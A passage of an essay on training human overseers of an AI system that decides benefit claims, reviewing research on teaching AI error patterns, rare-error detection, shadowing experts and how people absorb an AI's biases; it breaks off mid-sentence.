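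Of the 50 taught workers, 25 wrote accurate rules. Another 14 wrote rules that were too broad or too narrow, or that concerned the type of question instead of its topic. One such rule was that the AI was good at "people", when the real category was musicians. The remaining 11 wrote something irrelevant. Only 14 of 50 wrote accurate rules in a comparison group that studied cases selected in a different way, without the contrasting cases. The teaching method helped, but half the taught workers missed a pattern about as regular as an AI's errors can be.

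Teaching made little difference to overall performance. On a 0-to-100 scale of how closely an answer's words match the correct one, the taught group averaged 58.2 and an untaught group 57.6. The untaught group had an advantage, because its workers could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. Taught workers did better on questions they chose to answer themselves (67.6 against 57.6) and worse on those they handed to the AI (50.7 against 57.8).

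Workers with accurate rules scored 62.8, and those with inaccurate rules scored 53.5. Some of that difference is probably due to how carefully people read, since careful readers are likely to write better rules and also answer more questions correctly. Even workers with accurate rules often failed to follow them.

### Describing the errors in words

If half of trainees can't put the pattern into words, software could do it for them. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that finds groups of cases where people should change how they use the AI and writes a description of each.

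The method starts from records of people doing the task alone and with the AI. It represents each case as a list of numbers, so that similar cases lie close together, and searches for regions where people's existing habits lower their accuracy. It looks for regions that are neither tiny nor very large and where the same action is right in most cases. A language model receives 15 cases from inside a region and 5 from outside, and describes what sets the region apart. The algorithm then finds the outside case that best fits the description and the inside case that fits it worst, and the language model revises the description to account for them. In one example, the region consisted of empty highways at night. The first description didn't mention that the roads were empty, and the algorithm found a busy city street that resembled it. After two revisions, the description specified a "clear and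 uncongested highway".

Trainees first get a summary of how accurate people and the AI are. Each lesson begins with a case for the trainee to decide. The trainee then learns whether they and the AI were right, reads the description of the region and the recommended action, and can browse other cases from the same region. At the end, trainees repeat the lessons they got wrong.

Mozannar and colleagues tested this by asking people whether blurred road images contained a traffic light. People working alone were right 78.5% of the time, and the AI 79.0%. People who worked with the AI were right 77.2% of the time without lessons and 82.6% with them, a statistically significant improvement. People whose lessons used regions from an older algorithm, without the descriptions, were right 80.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than having no lessons.

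The lessons did not improve accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects. People were right 75.0% of the time without the lessons and 74.4% with them. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that this was because the AI, GPT-3.5, was much more accurate than people working alone (72.9% against 52.8%) and its explanations often already showed when it was unsure. Another group, which had no lessons but saw the recommendations next to the questions, was right 69.8% of the time, so written recommendations may do little good without practice in using them.

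Stringham and colleagues re-examined the failure on MMLU and found that there had been patterns to teach. GPT-3.5 got at least a third of the questions wrong in every mathematics subject, and two health subjects contained 37% of its errors on health questions. But the 2023 method was poor at finding such patterns. When its descriptions were compared with known patterns on a scale from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match), they never averaged more than 3.25, and descriptions that score 3 often omit something important. Giving GPT-4o all the errors and asking what they had in common usually worked better, with scores of up to about 4.5.

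Mozannar and colleagues had scored people's final answers, but a person can correctly distrust the AI and still not know the answer. Stringham and colleagues instead asked 20 people, mostly doctoral students and their friends, whether they would use the AI for each of 20 questions. The researchers then taught the participants the AI's strengths and weaknesses and asked about the same questions again. Eighteen people got better at anticipating the AI's failures. No comparison group answered twice without the teaching, so some of the improvement may come from seeing the questions a second time.

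The average also includes some large losses. Accuracy at anticipating failures rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios. Where people got worse, they seem to have applied descriptions to questions that didn't really fit them. A trainee with a written warning about foreign earnings could likewise apply it to a claimant who merely has a foreign bank account. The practice set should therefore include claims where a warning seems to apply but doesn't, even if the system got them right.

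No known study has repeated these teaching experiments with current models. Stringham's experiment taught participants about GPT-3.5, and the newest model in the researchers' error analysis was GPT-4o. On a set of school mathematics problems, five kinds of problem met the error-ratio threshold for GPT-3.5 and covered 38% of its errors, while only one did for GPT-4o, covering 11%. Some of this drop is automatic, since a more accurate model will have fewer groups above a fixed threshold. But it suggests that as systems improve, trainees may have fewer obvious patterns to learn, and a larger share of errors may fall outside them.

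### Correcting the error rate

Trainees who practise on the sample with 67 rare claims see the system fail on 11% of cases, compared with 2.3% in ordinary work. If they assumed the higher rate on the job, they would expect about five times as many errors as there are.

The office can recover the true rate by dividing each claim's contribution by its weight. The 67 rare claims each have a weight of 50, so together they count as about 1.3 claims, and their 20 errors count as 0.4. The 133 ordinary claims and their errors, which average 2.7 per batch, count in full. The total is 3.1 errors in about 134 claims, or 2.3%.

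This works on average but is unreliable for a single batch, because most of the estimate depends on two or three errors. A batch with two errors on ordinary claims would give an estimate of 1.8%, and one with four would give 3.3%. The office would do better to calculate the rate from all the claims its experts have reviewed and tell trainees the result.

Trainees may not act on that number, since they have just spent days seeing a different rate. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* cites earlier evidence that people search differently depending on whether their expectations about how often a target appears come from experience or instructions. The training could therefore end with a batch of claims in their natural proportions, so that trainees experience the true rate. Research on searching for rare objects gives some idea of what effect that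 would have.

### How rarity affects what people report

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, found that people become much less accurate when their target is rare. As targets fell from 50% of trials to 1%, the share that people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Experience doesn't remove the problem. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls it stubborn and cites evidence of it in radiologists and airport screeners.

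People are most likely to miss the rarest targets. In a game with 78 kinds of illegal item to find, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. If the benefits office's 1,000 rare claims are split evenly among ten kinds, each kind makes up only 0.1% of the work.

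People miss rare targets mainly because they become less willing to report them. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity had no reliable effect on how well people could tell targets from everything else, but it made them want much more evidence before reporting one. The average size of this increase is probably an overestimate, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data. People also search less thoroughly when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes studies in which searchers looked at fewer objects and decided more quickly that nothing was there.

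A change of criterion can greatly alter an overseer's results. Imagine two overseers who are equally good at telling the system's errors from its correct decisions, in the sense that standard signal detection theory gives them the same sensitivity. One is quick to flag a decision and the other is slow to. If each checked all 100,000 claims, the results might be:

| | Quick to flag | Slow to flag |
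|---|---|---|
| Errors flagged, out of 2,280 | 1,368 (60%) | 684 (30%) |
| Correct decisions flagged, out of 97,720 | 9,772 (10%) | 1,954 (2%) |
| Share of flags that are right | 12% | 26% |

The overseer who is quick to flag catches twice as many errors but raises about 11 extra false alarms for each additional error caught. That may be worthwhile if a false alarm takes an expert ten minutes to check and a missed error costs a family its income.

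Weighted practice could make people quicker to flag decisions as errors. In 2007, Wolfe and other researchers tried seven ways of improving the detection of rare targets, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, detection increased only when they inserted short bursts of trials where targets were common and people got feedback. This also increased false alarms. Caruso and colleagues add that people were still more willing to report a target after returning to trials with rare targets and no feedback. A trainee who finishes weighted practice expecting too many errors may therefore catch more of them.

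A final phase at natural frequency could undo this, especially if trainees get feedback after every claim. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shifted more when people received feedback on each trial than when they received none. Their explanation is that the feedback mostly confirms that there was no target, so people learn to expect none. In 200 claims at natural frequency, a trainee would see that the system was right on about 195 of them. Feedback at the end of a batch might avoid this, but the evidence on batch feedback comes from a single publication.

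Giving no feedback has risks too. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items into categories without feedback and, as one category became rarer, widened their idea of what belonged in it. An overseer might likewise start to treat sound decisions as errors. Checking a claim involves both searching the file for problems and judging what counts as one, so it is hard to say which tendency would be stronger.

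The experiments on teaching people about an AI's errors don't settle this, because errors were common in all of them. The AI was wrong on 8 of 15 test questions in the 2022 experiment and on about a fifth of the traffic-light images in the 2023 one. Nobody has shown that such lessons still help when only one decision in 44 is wrong.

A short final phase still seems worthwhile, mainly to get trainees used to the pace of the work and to long runs of correct decisions. The office could give feedback after each batch and return trainees to bursts of weighted practice once they are on the job. It shouldn't use the final phase as a test, because 200 claims contain too few errors to measure a catch rate. A test would need about 4,400 claims to include 100 errors. The office also can't measure the catch rate on a weighted sample and correct it with inverse weights. That correction works for the system's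 error rate because the system's past decisions are fixed. It doesn't work for the catch rate because an overseer who has just seen 23 errors in 200 claims will read the next file differently from one who has seen four.

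## What does shadowing an expert on rare cases add?

Suppose the system in the benefits office refuses a woman's claim because her earnings look too high, and she worked abroad for part of the year. An expert reviewing the claim might wonder whether the foreign figure is annual instead of monthly, phone her, ask for payslips, and work out which country's rules apply. A trainee in prediction training can't do any of this because the file is closed.

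Studying past decisions gives trainees no practice at gathering missing information. It also gives them little practice at noticing that a claim is unusual, because somebody has already labelled the rare claims and made them a third of the practice set. In live work, the only hint may be a foreign payslip in a day of ordinary files. Trainees also need to learn to reason without a reliable answer to check against, and a new kind of claim has no past decisions to study.

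Shadowing can teach these things if the trainee gradually takes over the work. One possible sequence has five stages:

1. The trainee watches an expert handle a few rare claims while the expert explains what they are looking for.
2. On later claims, the trainee reads the file first and writes down a decision, the reasons for it, and what further information they would request. The expert says nothing until the trainee has finished.
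3. The two compare their reasons as well as their decisions. They may both refuse a claim, one because of the earnings and the other because of a missing document, and then disagree about the next claim.
4. The trainee handles whole claims, including the phone calls, and the expert checks each decision before the office sends it.
5. The trainee decides alone, and the expert reviews some of the decisions afterwards.

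Surgeons traditionally learn by a shorter version, "See one, do one, teach one", which Beane (2020) describes in *Learning to Work With Intelligent Machines*. It leaves out the written judgement and the comparison of reasons. A busy office would be tempted to do the same, since both steps slow the expert down, but without them trainees may misjudge how much they have learned.

### Watching compared with doing

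Kardas and O'Brien (2018), in *Easier Seen Than Done*, showed people a short video of a skilled performance either once or 20 times. Viewers predicted how well they would do at their first attempt, and the researchers compared the predictions with actual attempts. The average scores were:

| Task | Predicted after 1 viewing | Predicted after 20 | Actual after 1 viewing | Actual after 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
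| Throwing a dart (points out of 100) | 34 | 44 | 27 | 21 |
| Moonwalking (rated from 1 to 10) | 3.2 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Tracing a maze (% match) | 56 | 68 | 48 | 49 |

In all three tasks, repeated viewing raised people's expectations but made no statistically significant difference to their performance. Different people made the predictions and the throws in the darts task, but in the other two tasks people predicted their own performance, so they were overconfident even though they knew a test was coming. Spending longer reading instructions for a different trick did not raise confidence in the same way. In another experiment, people who watched juggling and then simply held the pins became more realistic about their own ability.

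These are physical skills, and the videos were only a few seconds long, with no explanation. Kardas and O'Brien found that repeated viewing did help people keep track of the steps. Knowing the steps is probably a bigger part of casework than of darts, so trainees in the benefits office may learn more from watching. But they could still become overconfident after seeing an expert handle 50 claims smoothly. To judge whether they are ready, a manager should look at the judgements they wrote down before the expert spoke, not ask them how confident they feel.

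### Comparing reasons with a panel of experts

In the ShadowBox method, trainees commit to a judgement and then compare it with experts' judgements, without the experts having to be present. Neil Hintze, a battalion chief in the New York City Fire Department, developed it in 2008 to prepare firefighters for unusual events such as earthquakes and terrorist attacks. Klein and Borders (2016) describe the method and report its trials in *The ShadowBox Approach to Cognitive Skills Training*.

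The trainee reads a realistic scenario that stops at several decision points. At each one, they rank a few options and write down their reasons. The options may be actions, goals to put first, cues to watch or information to seek. The trainee then sees how a panel of experts ranked the same options and why, and notes anything the experts noticed that the trainee had missed. If the experts disagreed, the trainee may also see a minority view.

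Hintze tested the method on 29 recently promoted fire officers, who worked through four scenarios in a day. On the last scenario, officers who had seen the expert panel's answers scored 86.9 for how closely their rankings matched the panel's, compared with 73.6 for officers who hadn't. Hintze did not adjust for the officers' starting scores, so the groups may have differed from the beginning.

Klein and Borders then tried it with about 60 US Marines, using four scenarios about dealing with civilians. Marines who saw the experts' answers agreed with the panel's first choice on 46% of decisions in their first scenario and 59% in their last. Those who got no feedback agreed on 44% in the last scenario. The headline 28% improvement is the relative increase from 46% to 59%. Each scenario had only three or four decisions, so the gain is about half a decision. Eight of the 29 Marines who got feedback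 agreed with the experts less at the end than at the start.

In a second trial, 30 young army officers used the scenarios on tablets, and their agreement rose from 48% to 58% in under an hour. That trial had no comparison group, and everyone took the scenarios in the same order.

The value of matching a panel's answers depends on who is on the panel. Klein and Borders recruited eight experts and dropped five because their answers didn't fit the aim of gaining civilians' trust. This made sense for a course meant to teach that outlook, but the score therefore measures agreement with three people chosen partly for holding it. A benefits office that chose only experts who refuse doubtful claims would likewise train recruits to refuse them. The office could reduce this risk by including past claims whose correct outcome it later established.

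Klein and Borders acknowledge that the trials didn't test whether the trainees did their jobs better. Both worked for companies connected with the method. They also point out that the ready-made options act as strong prompts. A trainee who picks "ask for payslips" from a list of four might never have thought of asking. Live shadowing can test whether trainees would think of it themselves, because nobody supplies the list.

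The Marines answered each question twice, once with what they would do themselves and once with what they thought the panel would choose. Many disagreed with the panel. Asking both questions shows whether a trainee whose own answer differs from the experts' misunderstands them or understands them but disagrees.

### When trainees can only watch

A trainee can be present for every operation and still get very little practice. Matt Beane, who studies how people learn to use new technology, spent two years observing surgery at five US hospitals and interviewed people at 13 more. His paper, *Shadow Learning* (2018), found that trainees learned traditional open surgery well by gradually doing more of it, but got to do much less in robotic surgery.

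Beane later explained why. In an open operation, the senior surgeon and the trainee both have their hands in the patient most of the time. With a robot, the senior surgeon controls all the instruments from a console and can do the whole operation alone. The trainee would be slower and make more mistakes, so the surgeon has good reason not to hand over control. In Beane's example, the trainee would be lucky to operate for more than 15 minutes of a four-hour procedure, or about 6% of the time. He told UC Santa Barbara that trainees get "ten to twenty times less practice".

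Robots also changed how senior surgeons correct mistakes. In open surgery, a trainee who makes a mistake keeps working. In robotic surgery, the senior surgeon takes control away completely, and a trainee quoted by Medical Xpress (2018) described being "like a kid sitting in the corner with a dunce cap". Most of the trainees struggled to learn robotic surgery, but all finished their training legally allowed to perform it.

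The few who did learn used methods that the profession frowned on. According to Beane's IEEE Spectrum article, *Medical training in the robotics age leaves tomorrow's surgeons short on skills* (2022), some specialised in robotics early, at the expense of everything else. Some spent their spare minutes on simulators and surgical videos. Others found operations at the edge of their ability that they could perform with little supervision, for example by rotating into departments where the senior surgeons knew less about the robot and were less likely to spot poor work. Beane warns against copying these methods uncritically, since they can cause harm.

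His fieldwork shows how trainees lost practice, but it can't establish which method made the successful ones good, because those who specialised early may also have been the most talented or determined. The robot also makes no decisions of its own, so the study resembles work with an AI system only in what happens when an expert no longer needs a trainee's help.

Beane describes a closer parallel from Callen Anthony's research at an investment bank. Senior partners there interpreted company valuations produced with the help of algorithms, while junior analysts only fetched the raw reports. One group ignored this arrangement and had the juniors work on the analysis alongside the partners. The work took longer, and the juniors introduced mistakes that were hard to catch. But the juniors learned the whole valuation process, and the group discovered that valuations of the same company from the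 bank's different software packages sometimes differed by billions of dollars.

An expert in the benefits office with a queue of rare claims would also finish sooner without a trainee, so managers would have to set time aside for supervised work. But unlike operations, most claims can wait a day. A trainee can take a claim all the way to a decision, and the expert can check it before the office sends the letter. If the expert finds a mistake, they could point it out and hand the file back, so that the trainee still finishes the claim.

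### Fifty claims and forty kinds

Even a well-run office may not have the right claims available when a trainee needs them. Suppose its 1,000 rare claims a year fall into 40 equally common kinds, with 25 claims of each, and a trainee shadows 50 of them at random. The chance that any one claim is not of a particular kind is 39/40, so the trainee can expect to see about

40 × (1 − (39/40)^50) ≈ 29 kinds.

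The trainee finishes having seen 29 of the 40 kinds of claim, about half of them only once. The trainee sees fewer kinds if some are more common than others. If 10 kinds account for 700 of the 1,000 claims and the other 30 share the remaining 300 equally, the trainee sees only about 22 kinds.

Choosing the claims helps much more than adding to them:

| How the trainee gets claims | Claims shadowed | Kinds seen |
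|---|---|---|
| At random, all kinds equally common | 50 | 29 |
| At random, 10 common kinds and 30 uncommon ones | 50 | 22 |
| At random until every kind has appeared | 156 on average | 40 |
| Only when a kind the trainee hasn't seen arrives | 40 | 40 |

The last two rows assume that the kinds are equally common. In both, the trainee waits around eight weeks for about 156 rare claims to arrive. But in the last row, the expert explains only 40 of them and can use the ten remaining sessions to go over difficult kinds again. This requires somebody to recognise the kind of each claim when it comes in. The trainee should sometimes do that sorting, since it is practice at noticing what is unusual.

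Professions often set a minimum number of cases to guarantee experience. General surgery trainees in the United States must complete at least 850 cases, including 175 laparoscopic (keyhole) operations, according to *One step forward, two steps back*, an article on preserving surgical skill. The separate minimum for keyhole surgery matters because a single total can hide gaps. If every trainee in the benefits office had to shadow 50 rare claims, someone could meet that requirement and still miss 11 kinds. Requiring one of each kind would prevent this.

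Several trainees can watch an expert handle the same claim and write down their own judgements before the expert speaks, but only one trainee can be responsible for deciding it. If each trainee needs to decide 50 live claims under supervision, 1,000 rare claims are enough for only 20 trainees, even if the experts hand over every claim.

### Recorded and simulated cases

Recordings can cover the kinds of claim that don't turn up in time. Suppose explaining a live claim takes an expert an extra hour, so each trainee takes 50 hours of expert time. If three experts each spend an hour per claim writing down their decisions and reasons for one claim of every kind, the full set will take 120 hours. The recordings will save expert time by the third trainee, although someone still has to edit them and keep them up to date.

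Scotland's training programme for hospital physicians already uses recordings in this way. *Into the light* (Tallentire, Dick and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in which groups of doctors watch short clips of an experienced colleague managing a case such as septic shock. Between clips they discuss what is happening and what they would do, and sometimes they practise a procedure on a model. Each session needs only one facilitator.

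Many of the doctors preferred this to acting out a simulated emergency, which some found very stressful. Facilitators noticed that groups criticised a recorded expert more openly than they would a colleague who had just performed in front of them. That would be useful practice for overseers, who must be willing to disagree. A minority doubted that the videos added anything to an ordinary seminar. The evaluation relied on comments from learners and staff, so it doesn't show that anyone made better decisions afterwards.

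Some evidence from policing suggests that practice on simulated cases can change what people do at work. *Unique program uses behavioral science to help train police* (UChicago News) describes a Chicago course that combined immersive video with other officers' analysis of each trainee's actions. In a randomised trial with 2,070 officers, those who took the course recorded a 23% reduction in one measure of the use of force and remained as active on duty as those who didn't. The trial tested the whole course, so it can't separate the effect of the simulated cases from that of the other teaching, and using less force is a different outcome from handling rare cases correctly.

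Recorded expertise can also reach far more people than live shadowing. ShadowBox's *Case Studies* describes a 24-hour online course with 16 scenarios, open to more than 70,000 police officers in California. The course still includes four discussions led by experienced officers.

Beane recommends that learners struggle with real work, "not simulated" work, so that they can make mistakes and recover from them. But some of the successful surgeons in his study had rehearsed on simulators, and some trainees learned by annotating recordings of expert operations, because they had to identify each phase, technique and type of failure. The benefits office could use recordings to show trainees all 40 kinds, and keep live claims for trainees to decide under supervision. A simulated claim could also include a claimant for the trainee to question, and provide payslips only if the trainee asks for them.

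### When the experts retire

Shadowing takes time from the people an office can least spare, and it ends when they leave. These problems are smaller if the office starts early. Suppose ten experts handle the rare claims and stay for ten years on average. About one leaves each year, so the office needs to train one successor a year, which takes about 50 hours of explanation plus the time to check supervised decisions. But if the office delays training until five experts retire together, the remaining five will each have twice as many rare claims and a successor to train.

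Recordings made before the experts leave preserve some of their reasoning. But trainees can't ask a recording about a claim that differs from the one it covers, and the advice in it may become wrong when the entitlement rules change. Someone who still understands the work has to update the recordings, so recordings reduce the need for experts but don't remove it.

Bainbridge's concern about later generations of operators also applies to the successors. Someone who has only predicted the system's decisions and shadowed an expert on rare claims may never have decided an ordinary claim. Without a good sense of what is normal, they may find it hard to notice that a claim is unusual.

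In *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, Rousse and Scapini (2026) propose a form of apprenticeship meant to address this. Organisations would protect some junior roles and give the people in them limited assignments with real consequences. Novices would compare an AI's outputs with known examples, diagnose its failures from a shared library of cases, and hear from a human mentor why an output is or isn't good enough. Rousse and Scapini think AI could let novices see far more cases than a traditional apprenticeship offers, but insist on regular contact with a mentor or a community of peers.

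Nobody has tested the proposal as a whole. Rousse and Scapini's main example is an accountant who used ChatGPT to build a reporting system and caught its errors by checking the results against records she already understood. She had fifteen years of experience in restaurant accounting, so we can't infer much from her success about what a novice could do. They accept that novices need some training in the underlying work, but suggest that a new accountant need not do every reconciliation by hand before working with AI. They don't say how many would be enough. To provide similar training, the benefits office would need to have recruits decide ordinary claims themselves for a period before shadowing experts, even though the system could decide those claims faster.

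## Does learning to predict an AI system teach people its mistakes?

A recruit who has decided few claims unaided has little to compare the system's decisions with. If the office rewards trainees for matching the system, they may come to judge claims the way it does, and then they can't correct it. The main objection to prediction training is therefore that it could mis-skill the overseers it is meant to prepare.

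People can predict a mistake without believing it is correct. An experienced maths teacher knows that some pupils will add two fractions by adding the tops and then the bottoms, and doesn't start doing the same. But the teacher learned arithmetic first. The recruit may be learning the entitlement rules and how the system tends to decide at the same time, from the same files.

Suppose the system misreads annual foreign earnings as monthly and therefore refuses many people who have worked abroad. One trainee concludes that people with foreign earnings rarely qualify, while another realizes that the system is misreading the figure. Both will predict these refusals correctly and get the same score, but only the second trainee has a reason to overrule them.

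The system decides 98% of ordinary claims correctly, so trainees have little reason to distinguish its decision from the correct one, and they can easily confuse knowing what it will decide with believing it. Weighted practice can make this worse if the feedback shows only the system's decisions, because all 23 errors in the earlier weighted batch would then look like right answers.

### What shared errors cost

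The harm depends on how often the overseer and the system are wrong about the same claim. For decisions that are either right or wrong, the chance of this is

pq + r√(p(1−p)q(1−q))

where p is the chance that the system is wrong, q is the chance that the overseer is wrong when deciding alone, and r is the correlation between their errors. The correlation is zero if their errors are unrelated, and positive if the overseer is more likely to be wrong on claims that the system also gets wrong. The first term, pq, is the overlap that would occur by chance. The second term is the extra overlap from shared errors. Its square root is the product of the standard deviations of the two error variables, which converts the correlation into a probability.

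The system gets 300 of the 1,000 rare claims wrong, so p is 0.3. Suppose the overseer would get 200 wrong, so q is 0.2. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on 60 claims, and the overseer catches the other 240 of the system's errors. If the correlation is 0.4, the chance that both are wrong is

0.06 + 0.4 × √(0.3 × 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 0.133

so both are wrong on about 133 claims, and the overseer catches only 167 errors. The overseer is just as accurate as before, but the catch rate has fallen from 80% to 56%.

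| Correlation | Both wrong | System's errors caught | Correct decisions the overseer disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 240 | 140 |
| 0.2 | 97 | 203 | 103 |
| 0.4 | 133 | 167 | 67 |
| 0.76 (the highest possible here) | 200 | 100 | 0 |

The table assumes that every claim is either approved or refused, so two wrong answers on the same claim always match. The overseer is wrong on 200 claims in every row, so if the office always adopts the overseer's answer, it will make 200 errors whatever the correlation is.

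The correlation between the overseer's errors and the system's matters when claims they disagree on go to someone with time to settle them. If that person is always right, the only errors left are those the overseer and the system share. With unrelated errors, 60 remain after 380 second looks, compared with 133 after 233 second looks when the correlation is 0.4. The correlated case takes less work and seems to run more smoothly because the overseer and the system disagree less often.

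Training could therefore make a recruit more accurate but less useful as a check on the system. Suppose a recruit starts out wrong on 30% of rare claims, with errors unrelated to the system's, and would catch 210 of the system's errors. After prediction training, the recruit is wrong on only 20%, but the correlation between their errors and the system's has risen to 0.4, so they catch only 167. The training would look successful on an ordinary accuracy test, so the office also needs to check which claims the recruit gets wrong.

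### Errors that outlast the AI

The correlation of 0.4 is an assumption, but there is experimental evidence that people can adopt an AI's errors. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) asked people to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue with dark and light cells. Participants learned a simple rule, such as that a sample is positive if most of its cells are dark, and had to show they could apply it. Some then saw a simulated AI's recommendation above each sample. The AI was right except on samples with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones, where it was always wrong.

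In one experiment, the researchers switched the AI off after 60 samples. On the kind of samples the AI got wrong, people who had used it made errors 35% of the time while it was on and 18% after it was switched off, compared with 5% for people who had never had it. Much of the original effect therefore came from following advice on the screen. In another experiment, the error rate barely fell, from 37% with the AI to 33% without it, while people who started unaided misjudged only 7%. At those rates, overseers who had used the AI would catch 67% of its errors, and overseers who had started unaided would catch 93%.

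The errors also spread to new cases. Some later samples had equal numbers of dark and light cells, so they had no correct answer, and the AI had never made a recommendation on a sample like this. In the first of these experiments, people who had used the AI classified 58% of these samples in the direction of its bias, compared with 43% for people who had not used it. In the second, the figures were 74% and 53%. Vicente and Matute consider two explanations. People may have been slow to start examining samples carefully again, or they may have learned a new rule from the AI. The spread to new samples and the persistence of the errors in the second experiment both favour the explanation that people learned a new rule.

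These people already knew the correct rule, and about 81% of those in the second experiment noticed that the AI made mistakes. Knowing that a system makes mistakes therefore isn't enough protection. A recruit who is still learning the rules would be even less protected.

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, the same researchers (Vicente and Matute, 2026) repeated the effect and tested whether a warning would reduce it. They told some participants beforehand that AI can be biased and make mistakes. In one experiment, once the AI was gone, warned participants misjudged about 14% of the critical samples, compared with 28% for the others. Another experiment added a group that never had the AI's help. Error rates were 24% for people who had the AI but no warning, 15% for those who had both, and 6% for those who never had the AI. The warned group didn't differ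 significantly from either of the others, so this experiment leaves the size of the benefit uncertain.

Telling people the AI's error rate had a similarly uncertain effect. Participants who read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong followed fewer bad recommendations than those who read nothing about its accuracy. When they later worked without the AI, the informed group had an error rate of 7% and the other group 19%, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Participants who got no figure estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, reasonably close to the true 17%, yet many of them still followed its mistakes, which suggests that an overseer can know roughly how often a system fails without recognising the cases on which it fails.

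### When people answer first

Prediction training has trainees commit to an answer before they see the system's, but this may not protect them from learning its mistakes. Glickman and Sharot (2024) used the same order in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* and still found an effect. Participants saw 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces looked more happy or more sad on average. They then saw an AI's answer and could change their own.

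Exactly half of the sets were more sad. Earlier participants had answered "more sad" 53% of the time, and an AI trained on their answers did so 65% of the time, so the AI amplified a small human bias. New participants started at 49.9%. Over 300 sets with the AI, their first answers averaged 56.3% "more sad", and in the last block they reached 61.4%, about three quarters of the way from their starting rate to the AI's. They gave these first answers before seeing the AI's answer for that set, so they weren't copying it.

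A similar experiment that used other people's answers instead of the AI's produced no reliable change in participants' bias. This was partly because those answers were less biased, but it also mattered who participants thought had given them. When participants saw the AI's answers but believed they came from a person, their bias still grew, but only to 55.3% in the last block. Trainees in a benefits office will know that they are studying an AI system, so their situation is closer to that of participants who knew the answers came from an AI.

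People can learn good judgement from an AI in the same way. Glickman and Sharot also had people estimate the percentage of dots moving to the right. After working with an accurate algorithm, people's average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points raised people's own estimates by about 2 points, or 8% of its bias. In a follow-up where people worked only with the biased algorithm, their estimates were about 5 points too high. How much bias people absorb evidently varies a lot with the task.

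People also misjudged this influence. They reported that the accurate algorithm had affected them more than the biased one, although the measured effects were equally large. The office therefore can't rely on trainees to report whether they have absorbed the system's errors.

If everyone in an office trains on the same system, their mistakes may also become more alike. Glickman and Sharot measured shifts in average judgement, which don't show whether individuals came to agree with one another more. Shared mistakes would make a second reviewer, a common safeguard, less effective. If two overseers each catch 240 of the 300 errors, and their own errors are unrelated to the system's or each other's, they will both miss only 12. If each catches 167, they will both miss 59 when their misses are otherwise unrelated, and 133 when they miss the same claims.

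### How closely this resembles prediction training

None of these participants were asked to predict the AI. *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through vicarious learning* (Zhang, FeldmanHall and colleagues, 2024) came closer to this, although its participants learned about a person. The study used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything.

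Participants first responded to offers for themselves. They then responded on behalf of someone called the Teacher, and after each choice they learned what the Teacher would have wanted. Finally, they responded for themselves again. People seldom reject offers that give them more than half. But after choosing for a Teacher who usually rejected such offers, participants rejected them 9 to 12 percentage points more often when responding for themselves, and rated them as less fair. Participants whose Teacher accepted these offers showed no such increase.

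Learning to anticipate someone's decisions thus changed what people chose for themselves. A model in which they worked out the Teacher's general attitude to unfairness fitted their choices better than one in which they learned a separate response to each offer. A trainee who learns a system's general tendencies could likewise apply them to kinds of claim absent from training. But a preference about fairness has no correct answer, so adopting the Teacher's wasn't a mistake. People may resist more when they can see that a decision breaks a rule.

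The experiments compare with prediction training as follows:

| | What people had to give | When they saw the other answer | Later test without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicente and Matute | The correct diagnosis | Alongside the case | Yes |
| Glickman and Sharot, faces | Their own judgement | After answering | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | The Teacher's preferred choice | After answering | Yes |
| Prediction training | The system's decision | After answering | Up to the office |

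None of the three studies showed people the correct answer after each case in the main task, so all three resemble prediction training in which trainees see only what the system decided. Each study also lasted a single session, and Glickman and Sharot leave open how long the effect persists.

However, one result suggests that learning to predict a system doesn't always teach people its mistakes. In the baseball experiment by Glasgow and colleagues, the control group's only feedback came from a classifier that was often wrong, yet they still labelled about 98% of the images correctly themselves. But they could already recognise baseball, much as the maths teacher already knew arithmetic. The experiment suggests that prediction practice is fairly safe for people who can already do the task, but it provides little evidence about recruits who can't.

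The Hospital for Sick Children's *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care* describes a nurse practitioner, Mandy Rickard, who was overseeing a model that predicts the severity of a kidney condition in children. The model was in a silent trial, so its outputs did not inform care, but Rickard found that she could anticipate them. Over three years, the share of children with the condition whom she sent for invasive scans fell from 80% to 58%.

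The research team, whose paper Medical Xpress (2024) lists as *When the Model Trains You*, calls this "induced belief revision". The hospital considers the change beneficial, but the evidence comes from one clinician with no comparison group, and a lower scan rate doesn't by itself show that she caught every child who needed surgery. The team still regards the effect as a bias and suggests limiting clinicians' exposure to a model's influence, especially where one person provides most of the critical care. Prediction training does the opposite by deliberately exposing future overseers to the system's decisions.

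### Separate answer keys

The best reply to the objection is to change the feedback. For each practice claim, the office can store up to three answers: what the system decided, what an expert decided from the same file, and what proved correct after an appeal or a full investigation. The trainee first decides the claim, predicts the system's decision, and then says whether the predicted decision is wrong and, if so, which fact shows it. The trainee sees the stored answers, each labeled, only after completing these steps.

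The earlier example of experts who overrule the system on 400 of 1,000 rare claims shows why all three are useful:

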